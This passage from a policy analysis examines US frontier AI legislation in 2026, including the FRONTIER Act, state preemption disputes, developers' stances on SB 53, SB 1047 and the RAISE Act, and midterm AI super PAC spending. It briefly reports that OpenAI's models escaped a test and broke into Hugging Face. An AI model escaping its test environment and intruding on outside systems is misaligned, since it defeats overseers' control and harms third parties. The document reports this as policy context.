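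Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes three tiers of developer, each of which also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents |
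| Large | Revenue above $50 million, and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety plan, pass an annual audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion, and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Pay a licensed verifier to assess its safety continuously |

The compliance audit was now annual instead of six-monthly, but the largest companies would have a verifier with access to their records at any time. The bill also added a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only by making a fresh finding of danger. Disobeying an order could cost a developer $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

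This power came with a protection for developers. Such orders would be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. This might have prevented a repeat of the Fable episode, although officials could argue that export controls rest on other grounds. Unlike preemption, this protection would not take any authority from the states.

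Section 9(b) narrowed the preemption to three areas. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still pass laws to protect minors and to regulate the companies and people who use AI. This was close to the one-to-one preemption Bullock recommended. The word "new" is puzzling, because the summary lists existing California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The summary also gives no expiry date for the preemption, although Fiefia was still criticising a three-year provision in December.

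Both sponsors promised a single national standard in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a statement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. Five days later, Trahan's office published praise for the bill from nine organisations, which did not include CCIA.

The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it arrived, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action in early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that on 17 September Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. He called the process "frustratingly slow". He and Trahan had split up the June draft because, as a single bill, it could have gone to as many as eight House committees.

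Separate bipartisan talks in the Senate ran into trouble that month. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators disagreed about how far a safety bill should go, and that Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, made her concerns public. The dispute was at least partly about the rules themselves, so offering developers more would not have settled it.

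### The election and the new terms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). They also took six governorships, bringing their total to 30, and won full control of six more states.

In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the question combined the two subjects, the poll does not show how many voters had frontier models in mind rather than a data centre near their home. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

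On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that replaced Section 9(b) with floor preemption, which would let stricter state laws survive. She was also adding disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report relayed by Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

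The change removes most of the benefit offered to developers. Section 9(b) would have spared them new state requirements in its three areas, but under a federal floor they would still have to meet any that were stricter than the federal rules.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a 1 December panel at which CCIA, EPIC and Fiefia restated their positions. Schruers said that CCIA did not want preemption "for its own sake". It wanted one standard for all 50 states, which a federal floor cannot guarantee. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Courts could then resolve any direct conflicts between state and federal law in the ordinary way.

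Schruers's and Butler's positions would differ little in practice if the federal rules were strong enough, because states would have little to add and companies would face one standard. They disagree about what should happen if the federal rules turn out to be too weak. Full preemption would leave the public to bear that risk, while a federal floor would let states add requirements at developers' expense.

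Fiefia suggested that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. Section 9(b) divided responsibilities in almost the same way in July. But it would also have blocked the core of his Utah bill, which he plans to bring back. He thought even a temporary freeze was too long, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Neither he nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Schruers expected some progress but doubted that it would be comprehensive.

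### Why the trade failed

By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these bargains. Over 17 months, the benefits offered to developers had shrunk, while the requirements on them had mostly grown.

| Proposal | Relief from state law | Duties for frontier developers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Ten years, almost all AI laws | None | Senate removed it |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Three years, laws on AI development | Safety plans, audits, incident reports | Sponsors narrowed it |
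| Child-safety package, June 2026 | Three years | None specific to frontier models | No law |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Three subjects | The same kinds of duty, plus emergency orders | In committee |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Weaker state laws only | More incident reports, plus audits of self-improving AI | Text unpublished |

The election explains only the last of these changes. The relief had already shrunk from ten years to three, and from almost every AI law to three subjects, while Republicans controlled Congress and the White House. The 99–1 vote had shown that preemption alone could not pass, and Mythos had made safety rules more popular. Legislators may also have been anticipating the election. These causes overlapped, so their effects are hard to separate.

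Democrats expected to gain power, which gave them a reason to wait. Semafor reported in June that many of them preferred to legislate after the election, when they could claim more of the credit. Suppose the June terms were worth 60 to the public, after subtracting the harm from freezing state laws, and the same federal rules without a freeze were worth 100. If the public would otherwise have no protection, waiting makes sense only if the version without a freeze has more than a 60% chance of passing later. But if existing state laws provide protection worth 30, the threshold falls to about 43%. State laws therefore made it easier for Democrats to refuse a federal deal.

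Fear of losing power also fits the record, but here state legislators stood to lose it. In the earlier theory, the regulated firm resisted because a rule would weaken it. In this case the payment would have weakened the states, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter objecting to it. They said residents would lose protection, a plausible concern that would also explain why they signed.

The commitment problem is harder to see. The June draft addressed it by making both sides of the exchange expire together, but the draft still failed. Its critics worried less that developers would break the deal than that preemption would cover more than Congress intended. Developers had their own reason for doubt. The terms had changed twice in less than six months, before anything was signed, and a later Congress might change them again after a law passed.

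Some opponents disliked offering developers any concession in return for accepting regulation. Republican populists such as Josh Hawley were reluctant to give AI companies anything that looked like a win, and two union leaders called the June draft a "giveaway". In 1998 many legislators had felt the same way about protecting tobacco companies from lawsuits. It is hard to tell from a public statement whether a critic rejects all such trades or wants better terms.

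The developers' willingness to accept a deal is also uncertain, because Congress never offered them a finished one. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits. OpenAI's proposals fit that description. But a company risks little by supporting a bill that is unlikely to pass, and its lobbyists can ask for changes in private. Most of the public refusals came from legislators, states, unions and advocacy groups, but this does not prove that developers would have accepted the final terms.

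The new majority cannot impose those terms on its own. Democrats are four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills in the Senate. They are also well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto (290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate). Trump has asked for a minimally burdensome standard and for preemption, and a floor bill gives him neither. To get his signature on a law before 2029, Democrats may have to put some preemption back into the bill, even if developers would have accepted it without any.

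## Which AI rules developers accept without payment and which they resist

Frontier developers have accepted several binding rules without payment. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 gave them no preemption, no protection from lawsuits and no money, yet OpenAI and Anthropic now say they support all three. Developers fought hard against other bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of AI legislation up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. If a government knew why developers accept some rules and resist others, it could reserve side payments for the rules they would otherwise resist.

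### What a rule takes from a developer

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts AI rules by the harm they address, their design, and the company or person they target, from chip designers to end users. This helps a legislature write a rule, but asking what the rule takes from developers is more useful for predicting whether they will resist it.

- **Information.** The developer must publish its safety plans or report accidents, but it still decides what to train and release.
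- **Money.** It must pay for audits and security, or compensate people whom its models harm.
- **Control.** Somebody else can decide whether it may train, release or go on selling a model.

A halt can cost a developer far more than an audit. If a model brings in $2 billion a month, a $20 million annual audit costs about seven hours of revenue. A 90-day halt, the length of a final order under the FRONTIER Act, costs $6 billion, or 300 times as much. A developer that sees a 5% chance of such an order each year expects to lose $300 million a year, 15 times the price of the audit. Customers who leave during a halt also may not return.

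Rules that take decisions away from developers are often also the ones that cost them the most. A developer that resists such a rule may be protecting its revenue, its freedom to decide, or both.

### How developers responded to state and European rules

#### Information

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, mainly requires AI developers to disclose information. Companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it.

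OpenAI was less welcoming of SB 53. While the bill was pending, OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI had just made both commitments, so under its proposal the state law would have added almost nothing to its duties. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI also lobbied against the bill. A year later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), listed SB 53 among the laws that the company "has supported".

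Developers can choose whether to sign the European code, but they must comply with the AI Act behind it. Signing gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies, and one that declines must show it by other means. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected to the rest. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta remained subject to the Act, so it avoided fewer obligations than the publicity suggested.

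Developers sometimes resist disclosure rules too. At the end of 2025 xAI sued California over a different law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. Competitors could copy little from a safety plan but might learn a good deal from a description of training data.

#### Money

Illinois went further than California by requiring independent audits in SB 315, which both Anthropic and OpenAI backed. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a proposal for federal law, accepts annual audits for large developers, along with security requirements and enforceable penalties.

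According to the same document, liability law should keep developers accountable for severe harms and should not offer "blanket safe harbors". Ball's plan would protect certified developers from many lawsuits, but here a leading developer seems to be turning down the broadest form of that protection. The word "blanket" leaves room for narrower protection, such as a presumption that an audited developer took reasonable care. Still, a legislature should find out whether developers want immunity before it gives up victims' rights in order to grant it.

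#### Control

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to write safety plans, undergo audits, report incidents and be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue over catastrophic harm, and forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI told Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, that the federal government should make such rules. Meta argued that the bill would deter companies from releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic at first objected to the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm occurred. After legislators narrowed that power, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but said it was not certain. Elon Musk,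 who owns xAI, supported the bill.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a similar release ban in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the amended law.

| Rule | What it takes | Developers in favour | Developers against |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Information, money and control | xAI's owner; Anthropic, with reservations | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
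| EU code, 2025 | Mostly information | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI; xAI in part | Meta |
| SB 53, 2025 | Mostly information | Anthropic; OpenAI later | OpenAI at first |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Mostly information | Anthropic, OpenAI | None of these in public |
| SB 315, 2026 | Information and audits | Anthropic, OpenAI | None of these in public |

SB 1047 differed from the later bills in several ways, so the table can't show which feature caused the opposition. The RAISE Act is more informative, because Hochul's amendments removed the release ban but kept much of the bill. But the amendments also reduced the fines, and the public does not know which change mattered more to the companies.

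### The calls for regulation in 2026

Until 2026, the named developers argued mostly about disclosure. In June of that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough. He compared advanced AI to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before carrying passengers. He proposed that outside experts test each powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release.

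The accompanying framework from Anthropic (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research, according to Quartz (2026). Developers would report on risks at least every six months and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic suggests a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. Fines would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

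OpenAI's own proposal, published eight days earlier, would also require the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release. However, CAISI could only recommend changes, "not … approve or block deployments". If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the proposal, treats this as the sharpest difference between the two companies. OpenAI also wanted Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks.

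In July OpenAI was still trying to limit what states would ask for. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, approved of safety plans, incident reports and audits but warned of "policy creep" and argued that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company's June proposal had asked for reports of incidents involving models already in use, but in August it asked California to also require monitoring during training and testing, when the break-in had happened. On 9 September Lehane called for mandatory national rules and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

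The same statement endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously lobbied against, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. The endorsements cost the company less than the number suggests:

- SB 813, as noted earlier, does not oblige developers to hire a verifier.
- AB 1405 regulates AI auditors, and its main requirement starts in 2029, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) points out.
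- AB 1864 applies to companies that make synthetic DNA and the machines that produce it.
- SB 1119 protects children who use companion chatbots, and is the only one of the four that would put substantial new duties on a company like OpenAI.

The timing of the endorsements also limits their value as evidence. The legislature had already passed all four bills, and Newsom signed the first two that same day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

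Three days later Amodei published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, to coordinate on the pace of progress, and to support cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment, and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed. According to ETV Bharat, he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

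Meta did sign the White House accord of 29 September. The accord is voluntary, so signing it is not evidence that a company accepts binding regulation. A company that rejects the European code but signs the accord may prefer promises it can interpret for itself.

### What the political spending shows

Statements are easy to make, so they should be compared with what developers and their investors spent money on. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI policy in the 2026 midterms. The table uses the totals in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two races involving Leading the Future, one of the networks, were still undecided.

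| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

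Estimates of AI super PAC spending vary. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites an independent tracker that puts it at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The larger totals include at least some spending on state races.

Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First 59%, but the comparison means little because Leading the Future backed many candidates who were going to win anyway. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

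Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running in a Democratic primary there. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Stan reports that Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the nomination did not go to an opponent of state AI laws.

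The network's victory also alienated some of its own supporters. Brockman had given $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but withdrew after OpenAI employees protested. In Florida the network spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he then backed state AI regulation. In South Carolina two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Public First helped elect Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

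The general swing to the Democrats makes it hard to credit either network with the outcome. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and a former White House adviser quoted by NDTV Profit expects legislators to fear those voters more than they fear the super PACs. But a network needs less influence to stop a law than to pass one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made this point after the election, noting that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

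Anthropic's public statements are consistent with the donations that the company and Amodei have made. The company gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections, and Amodei personally gave the super PAC $1 million. OpenAI's position is less clear. It says it supports the RAISE Act, but a network that its president, Brockman, helped fund spent $8 million to keep one of the Act's authors out of Congress. Brockman gave as an individual, and his employees' protest suggests that he did not speak for everyone at OpenAI. A legislator deciding whether to trust OpenAI's support would still reasonably consider his donation.

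Much of the money for fighting state regulation came from investors rather than developers. Andreessen and Horowitz had reason to oppose it, because their firm owns shares in many start-ups, which have fewer lawyers and engineers to spare for compliance than OpenAI does. Meta also set up its own super PACs in 2025 to support state candidates friendly to the industry.

### Do developers accept rules because they are cheap?

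SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that must publish a safety plan. The leading developers already had such plans. CSIS's finding that successful bills mirrored industry practice fits well with the explanation that developers accept rules that cost them little. So does Anthropic's move from doubts about SB 1047 to endorsing SB 53.

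OpenAI resisted SB 53 although the law was inexpensive to comply with. In its letter to Newsom, the company complained mainly about a patchwork of state rules, and 1,000 bills were moving through state legislatures that year. A developer can reasonably oppose an inexpensive law if it expects the other 49 states to pass their own, or if it thinks the first law will make a stricter one easier to pass.

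OpenAI has also asked for expensive rules. It told California that stronger security for training and testing had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but asked the state to require it anyway. OpenAI may have had to pay for these safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in regardless of the law. In that case, a legal requirement would add little to its own costs while raising those of competitors that had not yet built them.

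### Do they want to bind their rivals?

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposal could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. Critics close to the White House make a similar argument. The best evidence for their view comes from OpenAI, which wrote in its 2025 letter that large firms could absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often could not.

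The proposals do not fit this charge well. OpenAI wants its federal rules to apply only to a "handful" of well-funded laboratories. Under Anthropic's framework, a start-up that earned $50 million and spent $200 million on research would have no duties. The only competitors the two companies would bind are each other, Google, Meta and xAI. This looks more like the mutual commitment described earlier, in which each firm is willing to take more care if the law makes the others do the same. In their September statements, both companies asked for common standards on pace, although either could slow down alone.

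If developers want rules that bind their rivals, those that are behind should also support limits on the most capable models, since those limits would hold back the leaders first. Meta is usually counted among the followers, yet it opposes a coordinated slowdown, so a rule that binds every developer doesn't necessarily appeal to all of them. Perhaps Zuckerberg expects to catch up anyway, or thinks the leaders would write the rules to suit themselves.

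Reputation is another possible motive for requesting regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to go public, and a company whose models have recently broken into other people's computers has good reason to reassure investors. Asking for regulation reassures them whether or not Congress passes any.

### Do they resist losing control?

OpenAI's June proposal is the most useful evidence on this question because it partly separates control from cost. The company agreed to let the government test its models before release, which would take time, and to publish the results, which could embarrass it, but it would not let the evaluator make the final decision. The opposition to SB 1047 and the amendment of the RAISE Act also suggest that developers object more to losing control than to bearing costs. In the earlier theory of the political replacement effect, incumbents similarly objected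 more to losing power than to losing income, though they wanted to keep their hold on government, while OpenAI wanted to keep authority over its own products.

This evidence is only suggestive, because a veto is expensive too. If an evaluator blocked a model that cost billions of dollars to train, the developer might lose the whole investment.

Anthropic is a clear exception, since it proposed giving the government a power to block its own releases, but there are reasons to discount this. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that the ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, so Anthropic did not expect to face such a law soon. The company may also think its models would pass the tests. And the proposed power is limited to four dangers, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Two days later,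 the administration used export controls against Anthropic's Fable model, which showed that officials could already stop a release without such protection. A statute with defined grounds might therefore leave a developer with more control than it has now.

Anthropic's proposal is still an exception. Anthropic wrote it before the Fable order, so the order can't have prompted it. Amodei has also given his own money to Public First, which supports candidates who want stricter rules. Two of those candidates, who have experience writing such laws, will now sit in the House. Amodei's explanation is that the dangers have become concrete enough to regulate. If he believes that, his company gains something from the rule that a less worried developer would not, and he should need a smaller payment, or none, to accept it.

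OpenAI may be moving towards the same position. In its September statement, it asked governments to set shared limits on when development should stop, which it had not done in its June proposal. But it did not say who could order a company to stop. It urged Congress to act before adjourning but did not name a bill, although the FRONTIER Act, which would create a power to suspend a model's development or release, had been before the House for almost seven weeks. If OpenAI publicly supported that section of the Act, it would be much stronger evidence of a shift than another call for regulation.

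Limits on training remain the hardest rules to get developers to accept. The blocking power in Amodei's June essay applies to deployment, not training, and he wrote that stricter measures should wait until the danger was greater. Both companies now talk about slowing development, but neither has proposed a statutory cap on it. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a pressure group of business leaders, asked the incoming Congress for a power to halt dangerous deployments. That request did not cover training either.

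### Leaders, followers and open models

The companies most willing to accept regulation, Anthropic and OpenAI, are among the leaders in capability and mostly keep their models on their own servers, so they can monitor how customers use a model and withdraw it if something goes wrong. A developer that publishes a model's weights can do neither, because other people have copies. An order to stop an open-weight release is useful only before publication, so a cautious regulator might refuse permission where it would have let a closed model go ahead on trial. The same rule can therefore restrict an open-weight developer much more.

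This may explain Meta's record better than its position in the race does. Meta has published the weights of many of its models, and it made this argument against SB 1047 when several competitors were making others. xAI's record is less consistent. Musk has publicly supported some of the strictest proposals, but xAI has sued two states over AI laws and signed only part of the European code.

In its September statement, OpenAI tries to accommodate open-weight developers by asking Congress not to let frontier safety rules become "open-weights policy by another name". It argues that most open models compete on cost, control and speed, not at the frontier. Exempting them on those grounds would be a familiar kind of side payment, and it might reduce opposition from Meta and from investors in smaller companies. But the public would bear the risk. OpenAI also predicts that open models will increasingly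 approach today's frontier. If today's best models are dangerous enough to need a government test, an open model that matches them in a year will be about as dangerous, and nobody will be able to recall it.
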